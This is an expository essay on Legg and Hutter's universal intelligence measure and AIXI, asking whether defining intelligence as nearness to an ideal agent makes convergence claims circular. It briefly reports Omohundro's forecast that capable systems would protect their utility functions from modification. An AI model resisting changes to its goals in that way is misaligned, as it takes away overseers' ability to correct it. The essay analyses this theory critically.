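# Defining intelligence as closeness to an ideal agent, and whether this makes convergence claims circular

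## The convergence claim and how a definition can make it true

According to the convergence claim, AI systems come to resemble an ideal agent as they become more capable. An ideal agent is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value under its beliefs and goals. Nobody has built one, and some versions could not run on any computer. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) made an early form of the claim in *The basic AI drives*. He predicted that self-improving systems would clarify their goals, represent them as economic utility functions and try to make their actions "approximate rational economic behavior".

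People make the convergence claim mostly because it would justify studying the theory of ideal agents now. Theorists have proved a good deal about these agents, but the theory fits present neural networks poorly. If future systems are closer to the ideal, the theory will fit them better. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make this argument in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. They write that knowledge about AI "in the limit" grows more relevant as systems become more powerful, though they concede that a significant gap still separates the theory from today's practice. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide the plans for a combustion engine.

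Omohundro went on to argue that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification. This is an alarming forecast about machines if capable machines really do approach the ideal, but if "approaching the ideal" just means "capable", it is still only a result about an imaginary agent.

### Agents, rewards and expected utility

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical feedback. An agent chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it acts on and receives observations and rewards from. A reward is a number that measures how good the agent's present situation is. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate these terms with a game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins,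 worth $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the amount won is the reward.

The expected value of a guess is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Two fair coins show one head half the time, no heads a quarter of the time and two heads a quarter of the time. Guessing 1 is therefore worth 50 cents on average, and guessing 0 or 2 is worth 25 cents.

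Now suppose the player thinks the coins are equally likely to be fair or to each land heads 80 percent of the time. The biased coins would show two heads in 64 percent of rounds and one head in 32 percent. Averaged over both possibilities, a guess of 2 is worth 44.5 cents, a guess of 1 is worth 41 cents and a guess of 0 is worth 14.5 cents. An ideal agent with these beliefs guesses 2, even if the coins are fair, and switches to 1 once enough fair-looking tosses have shifted its beliefs. So an ideal agent makes the best bet its information allows, but it can still be wrong and lose.

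Rewards come from outside the agent, whereas a utility function belongs to the agent and assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those numbers, and an expected utility maximizer is an agent whose choices can be described as maximizing that average for a single utility function. Utility and reward coincide for a player who only wants as many dollars as possible, but they can differ. A parent playing against a small child may want the child to keep the coins, and so value a wrong guess at 1 and a correct guess at 0. With fair coins, this parent does best by guessing 0 or 2, each of which is wrong three times in four. Either guess would be a mistake for the player who wants dollars, so the best guess depends on the utility function.

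### From capable machines to theorems about ideal agents

With these terms in hand, the argument for applying the theory to future machines runs as follows:

1. People will build highly capable AI systems.
2. Highly capable AI systems are close to the ideal agent.
3. So the results that theorists have proved about the ideal agent hold, at least roughly, for the systems that people will build.

The first premise is a forecast about technology. The conclusion also needs an assumption missing from the list, that theorems about a perfect maximizer still hold for agents that only approximate one. They may fail even for a slightly imperfect maximizer. But most of the dispute is about the convergence claim in the middle of the argument.

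Some research on ideal agents doesn't depend on the convergence claim. In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger explains why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, studied decision theory. He writes that the researchers wanted to fill gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning, and that the aim was never to make sure AI systems would be "decision-theoretic". That goal makes sense whether or not machines converge. But anyone who uses the theory to make predictions about machines has to say what kind of statement the convergence claim is.

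The claim that more capable systems converge on an ideal agent may be true by definition. Suppose theorists pick a measure, show that a certain ideal agent gets the highest possible score on it, and then call a system more capable the higher it scores. Every gain in capability is then a step toward the ideal agent's score, however the system achieves it. The best-known such measure is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, which adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, maximizes this score "per definition". They place AIXI at the end of a continuum of intelligence, which increasingly powerful systems approximate from below. On this scale, we can know that the more capable of two machines is nearer the end without inspecting either.

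The convergence claim may also be a theorem, which starts from one property and proves that another follows. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) reports an example by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They suppose that an agent faces many altered versions of a decision problem and has low regret in all of them. Regret is the gap between an agent's performance on a task and the best achievable performance. They prove that, under certain regularity assumptions, such an agent's choices almost always determine an approximately correct causal model of the part of the environment that matters for its utility. Low regret is defined in terms of performance, so it took a proof to connect it to a causal model of how the world works.

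The premises of a theorem in a sense already contain its conclusion, which makes theorems somewhat like definitions, but a theorem can still tell a researcher something new. A researcher can check whether a machine has low regret before forming any view about causal models, and then learn something from the theorem that the check did not show. The theorem does not establish, however, that someone will build a machine with low regret across so many variations. An older result has the same limit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences obeying four axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, objects that this theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer.

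The convergence claim may instead be an empirical generalization, tested by measuring ability and resemblance to an ideal agent separately and checking whether they rise together. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, predicts that highly optimized agents will look coherent to human observers, because strong and general optimization should weed out behavior that wastes resources in easily visible ways. The article lists ways this could fail, such as a system that cannot modify itself and gets its capability from running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power. Because the prediction could fail, it is informative if it holds. The strength of the effect is also an empirical question that a definition can't answer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) finds some pressure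 toward coherence but allows that it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

### Score, behavior and mechanism

"Close to the ideal agent" also has more than one meaning, so the convergence claim comes in three versions. The score claim is that as agents become more capable, their total scores on a measure approach the ideal agent's score. The behavior claim is about which actions an agent takes, and the mechanism claim is about what goes on inside it, such as whether it has goals, a model of the world and a planning process. *Ideal agent*, a short online text on the theory of agents, similarly separates ideal behavior from ideal structure, and treats behavior as easier to define. It also denies that there is a single ideal agent, since one can ask for the best computable agent or the best agent that runs within a given time limit. Its companion piece *Agents are dangerous* makes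 the strong mechanism claim that the structure of a utility maximizer is "instrumentally convergent", meaning roughly that it is useful for reaching almost any goal.

A longer version of the coin game shows how much these claims can differ. The game has ten rounds with fair coins. A correct guess pays $1 in each of the first nine rounds and $100 in the last. Here, "capable" means "has high expected winnings in this game".

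| | Guess in the nine $1 rounds | Guess in the $100 round | Expected winnings | Guesses shared with the ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | 1 | 1 | $54.50 | 10 of 10 |
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | $29.50 | 9 of 10 |
| Agent B | 0 | 1 | $52.25 | 1 of 10 |

Agent B is more capable than agent A, so the definition guarantees that its score is closer to the ideal agent's. But B makes the same guess as the ideal agent in only one round out of ten, compared with nine out of ten for A, so the more capable agent shares fewer guesses with the ideal agent. B also shows why the assumption about approximation matters. Although B earns about 96 percent of the ideal agent's expected winnings, the statement "it guesses 1 in every round" is true of the ideal agent and badly wrong about B.

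Weighting mistakes by their cost turns the behavior claim back into the score claim, because the weighted count is just the gap in expected winnings. A defender could argue for the weighting on the grounds that B's nine mistakes cost 25 cents each, for a total of $2.25, while A's single mistake costs $25. That is a fair reason to send B to play instead of A, but for the behavior claim to add anything to the score claim, likeness has to be measured by something other than the score.

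It also needs a fixed utility function. B's guesses are flawless for a player who wants to lose the small rounds and win the large one. AI Impacts points out that any history of behavior is consistent with some utility function, since some utility function always ranks that history above all others. If the observer may choose the utility function after seeing what the agent did, then every agent behaves ideally, even the weak ones. In a forum question about likeness to utility maximizers, *What do people mean when they say that something will become more ...*, the questioner raises this difficulty by asking how to say, without circularity, which utility function an agent "wants" to maximize. The questioner leans toward counting only preferences that stay the same over time and under small disturbances.

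Even a perfect score and perfect behavior don't settle the mechanism claim. Suppose two more players each have expected winnings of $54.50. One works out the probabilities, multiplies them by the stakes and compares the results. The other is a card with the numeral 1 printed on it, which an assistant holds up in every round. In Legg and Hutter's formal framework, these are the same agent, because they define an agent as a function from the interaction history to the probabilities of the next actions and deliberately leave open how it arrives at those probabilities.

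The card would do badly in a more varied game, and any player that succeeds across a wide enough range of tasks might need something like a world model. The Richens and Everitt theorem supports part of this idea, but Levine points out that the theorem does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the causal model internally. He adds that a system trained to maximize a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when deployed in an environment unlike its training environment.

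### What "circular" means here

The convergence claim is circular if the definition of "capable" already contains the conclusion. If "more capable" means "scoring closer to the ideal", then "more capable systems score closer to the ideal" becomes "systems that score closer to the ideal score closer to the ideal". That sentence is true whatever engineers build, so no observation of a machine can support it and no prediction about a machine follows from it.

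The three-step argument can still work under such a definition, but the forecast becomes the step that needs evidence. "People will build highly capable systems" now means that people will build systems that score close to AIXI on the universal measure. Progress in writing software or proving theorems supports this forecast only if it comes with a higher score on that measure, which it may not. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialized algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI is sure to win only as the set widens toward all computable tasks. If someone defends the forecast using the everyday sense of "capable" and the convergence claim using the defined sense, the conclusion does not follow, because the word has changed meaning between the two steps.

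None of this is a reason to reject the definition. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale for comparing people, dogs, flies and robots, and a scale can do that without predicting anything. On the temperature scale, for example, colder bodies are nearer to absolute zero by definition, so physicists don't count that as a discovery. They did discover that mercury loses all electrical resistance at about four degrees above absolute zero. They needed the temperature scale to state this, and a separate instrument to measure the resistance.

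## How the universal intelligence measure was derived from its own best agent

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000. In 2007, he and Shane Legg published the universal intelligence measure, written Υ, on which AIXI gets the highest possible score. They derived the measure from a ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI, so AIXI's top score follows from how they constructed the measure and is not an empirical finding.

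### The formula

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition, on which intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into this:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

An agent π's score is a weighted sum of the total reward V(π, μ) it can expect in each computable environment μ. The weight shrinks as the environment's complexity, K(μ), grows.

An environment in this sense is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. The reward is part of the rule, so chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are different environments. Legg and Hutter include only rules that a computer program can calculate. Without this restriction, some environments would have no finite description, and most would have too little structure for an agent to learn from.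 The restriction still allows chance. The coin game counts as a computable environment because a short program can calculate the probabilities of the tosses, even though no program can predict the tosses themselves.

Defining the value V(π, μ) requires deciding how much early rewards count relative to late ones. Suppose a steady agent earns 0.9 in every round, while an explorer averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the steady agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The standard approach, discounting, shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every round of delay. But with a factor of 0.95, an agent plans only about 20 rounds ahead, and for any fixed factor, some task requires planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition without a discount factor to choose, so they admit only environments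 whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The timing of rewards is then already part of each environment.

An environment's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The weights can't all be equal, because equal weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity.

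Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. The weights are meant to reward this preference for simple patterns on average, though it can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes one at a time and hands over each note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player has learned to say yes, and in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. But a game with a special thirteenth round generally takes a longer program to describe than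 one without it, so this kind of luck adds little to a score.

These weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points to a more basic assumption, that one can compare performance in different environments on a common scale and add it up. Both objections affect what "closer to the ideal" means, because changing the weights can change which agent ranks highest.

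### Which agents score well

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but Legg and Hutter can still argue that one simple agent scores higher than another. They rank an agent that acts at random lowest, leaving aside agents that try to do badly. The random agent gets some reward in environments that give reward regardless of what it does, but it doesn't exploit patterns in any environment.

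IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess, and chess has a small weight in the sum. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten, this learner takes the action it estimates will bring the highest next reward, and otherwise it acts at random. Deep Blue would easily beat it at chess, but the learner can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments that Deep Blue cannot handle at all.

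They then improve the learner in two steps. First, they let it remember the last two rounds. It can then exploit an environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one, which the basic learner cannot do because its table does not connect one action with the next. Second, they have it add up the next two rewards instead of considering only the next one. This helps in an environment that works like a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward every round. Climbing earns nothing, but the ride down in the next round earns a large reward. A climb and a ride together earn more than five times as much as two rounds of rest, so the improved agent climbs, while an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom unless a random action sends it up.

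In this series, the more capable agents also work more like an ideal agent, since each one uses more of the past or looks further ahead. This gives little support to the mechanism claim, because Legg and Hutter built each learner by adding an ability to the one before, so the pattern doesn't show how higher-scoring agents work in general. They say that for more complex agents, it is usually hard to establish which of two agents scores higher. They also leave open how a human would score, and wonder whether people would score much above some machine learning algorithms, given how much of the brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses.

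### How AIXI chooses its actions

AIXI carries memory and foresight to the limit. It uses its whole history and considers every possible continuation, which takes unlimited computing power. In each round it does the following:

1. It lists every program that could be its environment and discards those that do not fit what has happened so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight, which halves with every additional bit of length.
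3. For every possible policy, meaning a complete plan of how to respond to whatever happens, it works out the future reward under each program and takes the weighted total.
4. It takes the next action of the policy with the highest total, observes the result and starts again.

Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a formula for this choice. In simplified notation, AIXI follows the policy

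arg max over p of Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(p, q)

where p is a policy, q is a program that fits the history, ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits and V(p, q) is the future reward of the policy in that environment. "Arg max" means the policy for which the sum is largest.

This sum has the same form as Υ. Before the first round there is no history, so AIXI has not yet discarded any program. It picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of expected rewards over all computable environments, and that sum is what Υ measures. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, make the identity explicit. They combine all the environments into one weighted mixture, which they call ξ, and show that an agent's intelligence score equals its expected reward in that mixture. They define AIXI as an agent that is optimal in ξ. The proof that AIXI has the top score then takes one line:

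Υ(AIXI) = V(AIXI, ξ) = max over π of V(π, ξ) = max over π of Υ(π)

The published versions differ in some details, such as whether they discount rewards and which environments they include. The argument works for any version in which the agent and the measure use the same environments, weights and method of adding up rewards.

Every agent, including AIXI, scores strictly between 0 and 1, because one computable environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does and another gives none. AIXI has the highest weighted total across environments, but a specialized agent may still outscore it in a particular environment, because AIXI starts without knowing which one it is in.

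### From the agent to the measure

In his 2000 report *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter first defines AIXI and then introduces an "intelligence order relation". Under this relation, one agent is at least as intelligent as another if its expected future reward is at least as high after every possible history. He calculates the expectation with AIXI's own weights. Because AIXI maximizes this expected reward, Hutter concludes that it is the most intelligent agent under the relation. He repeats the definition and the conclusion almost word for word in the later paper.

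Legg and Hutter say that Υ's connection with AIXI is "not coincidental", because they derived Υ from the order relation, which in turn "was constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI". To rank one agent above another, the relation requires it to do at least as well after every history, so two agents are left unranked if each does better after some histories. Υ counts expected reward only from the start of the interaction and gives a single number, so it can compare any two agents. AIXI ranks highest under both the relation and Υ because both use its weights.

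Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber describe the connection in the same way in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011). They call the measure a "dual" of Hutter's framework and write that AIXI achieves the highest score "per definition". Hutter has also used the opposite order, writing in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that the measure and the order relation "in turn define" the most intelligent agent, AIXI. Either order works mathematically, because anyone who has the weights can write down both the measure and the agent that maximizes it.

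The order of derivation matters to anyone who wants to use AIXI and the measure as evidence for each other. If one researcher had defined intelligence and another had independently designed an optimal agent, and that agent had scored highest, the agreement would have been some reason to trust both. Because the measure was derived from AIXI, the agreement was guaranteed. Hutter wrote in 2000 that a proof that the order relation reliably ranks intelligence would also prove AIXI universally optimal. He believed the relation was reliable but did not claim to have such a proof. Legg and Hutter's argument for Υ does not depend on AIXI alone, since they also appeal to its fit with experts' informal definitions of intelligence.

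### An example with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Suppose also that the only possible agents are the three in this table:

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score | Gap to the best score | Score with the weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
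| Specialist | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.275 | 0.4375 | 0.575 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2125 | 0.425 |
| Best agent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7125 | 0 | 0.5625 |

The best agent earns half as much in C as the specialist, but C has so little weight that this barely lowers its total. The generalist scores higher than the specialist and is also closer to the best score. The score claim has to hold here, because an agent's gap to the best score is 0.7125 minus its own score.

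The same would be true of any measure with a highest possible score. The derivation from AIXI also explains why an expected utility maximizer gets the highest score. When a measure is a weighted sum of expected rewards, the agent that maximizes it acts as though the weights were its initial beliefs about which environment it is in, so choosing the weights also sets the beliefs that the ideal agent acts on.

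If the weights are reversed, so that A counts for 1/8 and C for 1/2, the specialist's score rises to 0.575 and the former best agent's falls to 0.5625. Neither the agents nor their rewards in any environment have changed, but the specialist is now the ideal agent and the generalist is the furthest from it. Agents with higher scores are closer to the ideal on both scales, but the two scales rank the agents differently.

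### The choice of reference machine

The weights in Υ depend on the choice of a reference machine, a universal computer that serves as the standard for program length. An environment with a short program on one machine may need a long one on another. But any universal computer can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to an environment's complexity.

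Each bit of difference in complexity doubles or halves a weight, so a twenty-bit translation program allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admit that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, and they report that the ranking of their simple learners is not very sensitive to natural choices of reference machine.

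Leike and Hutter show how much a bad choice of reference machine can matter. They start with any computable policy, however foolish, and construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the environment gives no more rewards. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a large weight. An agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would see in the ordinary mixture, so it never gets evidence that departing is safe. Because AIXI maximizes expected reward, it keeps following the policy rather than risk losing all future reward.

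With one setting of Leike and Hutter's construction, AIXI believes that departing from the policy is worth less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. They apply this to a task in which the agent earns a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. If the foolish policy gets every third bit right, so does AIXI, and an agent that guesses at random does better. An AIXI that cares only about the very next reward is an exception, because no threat about the future can deter it.

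This has three consequences for Υ. An AIXI built with one reference machine can score almost as low as possible on a measure built with another. Even with AIXI held fixed, the measure can be chosen to give nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action and rewards every other, so that AIXI scores at most 0.01 while the best agent scores at least 0.99. And for any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

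So "close to the ideal agent" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the reference machine. An agent that does nothing is almost ideal under one reference machine but not under another. The claim that agents with higher scores are closer to the ideal is empty, because it holds equally well on scales that rank the same agents in opposite orders.

A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and they discuss ways to rule them out. One could require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. They also report that Markus Müller looked for a natural machine by studying how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the probability distribution he needed does not exist. Some sensible restriction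 may still keep the rankings reasonably stable, but whoever adopts it needs a reason from outside the formula for Υ to prefer some machines to others.

### What holds by construction and what needs a proof

AIXI achieves the maximal score on Υ by construction, provided that the agent and the measure share a reference machine. Legg and Hutter also make a stronger claim, that AIXI eventually reaches the best possible performance wherever some general agent can. A substantial theorem lies behind this claim, but it establishes less about AIXI than their wording suggests.

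The theorem comes from *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, which Hutter published in 2002. He calls a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its average reward approaches the best achievable average in the long run. Some classes have such a policy, and for these Hutter proves that an agent that maximizes expected reward over a weighted mixture of the environments is also self-optimizing. This doesn't follow from the agent's definition alone, because maximizing an average over many environments might have left the agent with poor results in some of them forever.

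But the proof requires a class of environments for which self-optimizing policies exist, and none exist for the class of all computable environments. Hutter gives an example with two environments. In one, taking action 0 first leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and taking action 1 first leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the other, the actions have the opposite effects. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has to choose before it can learn anything, so any general agent, including AIXI, will end up in hell in one of them. Hutter also notes that the approach behind the theorem uses a different agent for each class of environments, built from a mixture over that class. AIXI is a single agent with a mixture over all computable environments, so the theorem does not carry over to it.

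AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, though not of those it avoids. It is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy and any given rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. They conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". In a narrower class, where no mistake is permanent, an agent built from a mixture over the environments can approach the best possible performance if it plans further and further ahead.

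Hutter also mentions the option of treating AIXI as optimal by construction. Statisticians do something similar with slot-machine problems, in which a gambler must choose among machines with unknown chances of winning. They assume some initial beliefs about those chances, calculate the policy with the highest expected winnings and widely regard the result as optimal. This is a reasonable use of the word "optimal", but AIXI's optimality then follows from the beliefs Hutter gave it, which brings back the question of which reference machine to use.

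None of these results is about the machines that people build. The self-optimizing theorem describes what certain agents achieve in the long run if they can consider every environment in a class, and AIXI cannot run on any computer. Hutter does define a computable relative, AIXItl, which is more intelligent, according to a modified order relation, than any other agent with a program of at most l bits and a running time of at most t. Its own computation time is of the order of t·2^l, so for programs of just 100 bits it takes about 10^30 times as long as the agents it is compared with. Whether engineers will get close to such an agent depends on technology. Genewein and colleagues forecast the resources available to real systems from growth rates instead of theorems about AIXI. They multiply yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher investment and 3 times from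 more efficient algorithms, and round the result down to a tenfold increase in effective computing power per year.

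## The case that the definition is sound

Defenders of the universal intelligence measure, Υ, can accept that AIXI gets the top score by construction. They mainly argue that Υ formalizes an idea of intelligence that experts already held. If that idea is right and the formula fits it, AIXI ranks highest because of what people already meant by "intelligent".

### From expert definitions to a formula

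This procedure, which philosophers call explication, replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one that keeps what mattered in the original. Legg and Hutter start from ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists. Dearborn defined it as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", Bingham as the ability to solve new problems, and Sternberg as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life within their own society. Legg and Hutter find three ideas running through the list. Intelligence is a property of an individual who interacts with an environment. It involves succeeding at some goal, though the definitions don't specify which goal. And because the experts stress learning and adaptation, the individual can't know the whole environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combine these ideas into an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve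 goals in a wide range of environments.

Each part of that definition becomes part of the formula. Goals become rewards, because a tester can't explain a goal in words to a dog or to most machines, but can train either with rewards. The wide range of environments becomes all computable environments. Simple environments get extra weight because of Occam's razor, whose use ordinary intelligence tests already reward. Anyone who accepts all these steps has to accept AIXI as the most intelligent agent. Legg and Hutter call this reasoning the core of their case, and conclude that Υ deserves the name "intelligence" if the informal definition is reasonable and the formalization holds.

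Where a formula came from doesn't settle whether it fits the concept. This matters because Hutter had defined AIXI before he and Legg defined intelligence, so a critic may suspect that they worked backward from the answer they wanted. Hutter also has a broader reason for wanting a formal definition. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he compares intelligence to temperature and energy, which were vague notions until scientists formalized them. He concedes that human intelligence is probably messy and claims only that ideal rational behavior seems to capture its essence. Even if no single definition covers every aspect of intelligence, he thinks the best available formal one is worth studying.

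Experts agree less than they seem to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) credits Legg and Hutter with finding that definitions of intelligence converge on their idea. But Legg and Hutter chose their ten definitions because they thought these took a similar perspective, and they discuss others that fit less well. Defenders of this kind of definition also disagree about how much psychologists have to offer. *What is Intelligence?* relies on them, but the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008), reviewing Legg's larger catalogue of 71 definitions in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts". He found ideas close to his own among the 18 from AI researchers.

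The formula also leaves out how an agent succeeds, which several of the ten experts included in their definitions. Wechsler's definition mentions thinking rationally, and the American Psychological Association's mentions reasoning and overcoming obstacles "by taking thought". Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities and leave open which capacities produce it, since a machine might have some that people lack. Their definition therefore doesn't imply that an agent with a high Υ reasons.

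### The comparison with randomness

A common complaint about Υ is that nobody can calculate it. Legg and Hutter answer by comparing it to Martin-Löf randomness, a mathematical definition of randomness for infinite sequences. Roughly, a sequence is random in this sense if it has no significant regularity, or equivalently, if no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests, and a sequence that passes them all may still have a pattern they missed.

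Anyone who knows a particular set of randomness tests can construct a sequence that passes all of them but has a regular pattern. The digits of pi also pass the usual statistical tests, even though a short program can print them. Defining randomness as passing a set of tests would be more practical, but it would count such sequences as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should keep the strong definition and look for better tests.

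Intelligence tests have the same weakness. The psychologist Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer might get a respectable IQ score using special routines for completing number series, matching shapes and solving analogies, yet be nearly useless at anything else. This machine would be intelligent by Boring's definition, but by theirs it would be narrow and its score would show a flaw in the test.

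Researchers can also build practical tests that approximate the ideal. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test grades letter puzzles by a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity that accounts for running time. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 on this scale, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x has 12. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave intuitively reasonable results when people took it. Their main criticism is that it only tests whether the subject can spot patterns, whereas Υ also covers environments that respond to what the agent does.

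The comparison with randomness answers the complaint about calculation, but Υ depends on the choice of reference machine in a way that randomness doesn't. Switching machines can reverse the ranking of two agents on Υ. It never changes whether an infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random, because it changes description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible in an infinite sequence. Mathematicians therefore have one ideal of randomness to test for, but the definition of intelligence doesn't specify a machine, so it doesn't settle on one ideal.

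### Why a high score might be worth having anyway

Legg and Hutter also argue that their measure, Υ, is meaningful whether or not people call it intelligence. An agent with a high Υ performs well in most simple environments and many moderately complex ones, so it would be a powerful and flexible technology.

Psychologists usually show that a test is meaningful by checking whether its scores predict something else, such as how well children will do at school. Legg and Hutter list such predictive power among the virtues of a good test, because it shows that the score reflects more than skill at answering the test's own questions. But it is hard to know what a score should predict for animals or machines. They remark that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. So instead they defend Υ by appealing to the value of the performance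 itself.

Legg and Hutter use the same appeal to dismiss objections about what goes on inside an agent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for an intelligent speaker by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They respond similarly to John Searle's argument that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. If understanding improves performance in some environment, it already raises the agent's Υ score, and if it has no measurable effect, it is irrelevant to their goal of building "powerful and flexible machines".

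This defense is strong for someone who wants a machine that does well across all computable environments, but a buyer usually wants one for a particular job. An agent could fail completely in an environment described by a twenty-bit program and lose at most about a millionth of a point. A hospital or a factory would presumably take a far longer program to describe, so it would count for far less in the score. The buyer has to assume that an agent that learns well in many simple environments will also learn well in the hospital. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about the agent and doesn't follow from its score.

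### Optimization power

Υ belongs to a family of definitions on which intelligence is success in reaching goals. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes another member, which measures how small a target an agent can hit. If all outcomes count equally, the formula is

optimization power = log₂(N / n)

where N is the number of possible outcomes and n is the number that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent achieves its fourth choice. It has reached one of the best four, which a random pick would do once in 256 tries. Since 256 is 2 multiplied by itself eight times, the agent has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Its first choice would have been worth 10 bits, the most that any agent can get in this case.

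A lucky agent could also get 10 bits. To separate skill from luck, Yudkowsky suggests rating plans instead, by how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all the available plans. An ideal agent always picks the plan with the highest expected utility, so it gets the top rating by definition, much as AIXI does on Υ.

The formula for outcomes uses only the agent's ranking. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them by 5, leaves its score unchanged, so an observer can compare agents that want different things. In the earlier example, a parent plays the coin game against a small child and tries to lose. Υ counts rewards from the environment, so losing skillfully lowers the parent's score. Optimization power measures the parent by the parent's own preferences, so losing is a success.

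The observer then has to find out what the agent wants. If someone flips a coin thirty times, the resulting string is one of about a billion, and a mind that wanted exactly that string would have exerted 30 bits of optimization. To rule out inferring such a preference just from seeing the string, Yudkowsky requires that assumptions about preferences improve predictions. The observer uses some of the evidence to infer what the system wants and some to infer how powerful it is, and then predicts further outcomes. If the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the added assumptions, there is no reason to treat the system as having preferences. For instance, there is no need to suppose that a coin wants to land heads when "it always lands heads" predicts just as well.

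This requirement gives the defenders a prediction that could prove false, which the formula for Υ doesn't provide. Anyone who calls a particular system a strong optimizer predicts that it will keep reaching outcomes it prefers. They don't have to predict how it will reach them. Yudkowsky thinks talk of optimization is most useful when an observer can foresee a narrow final outcome but not the steps in between.

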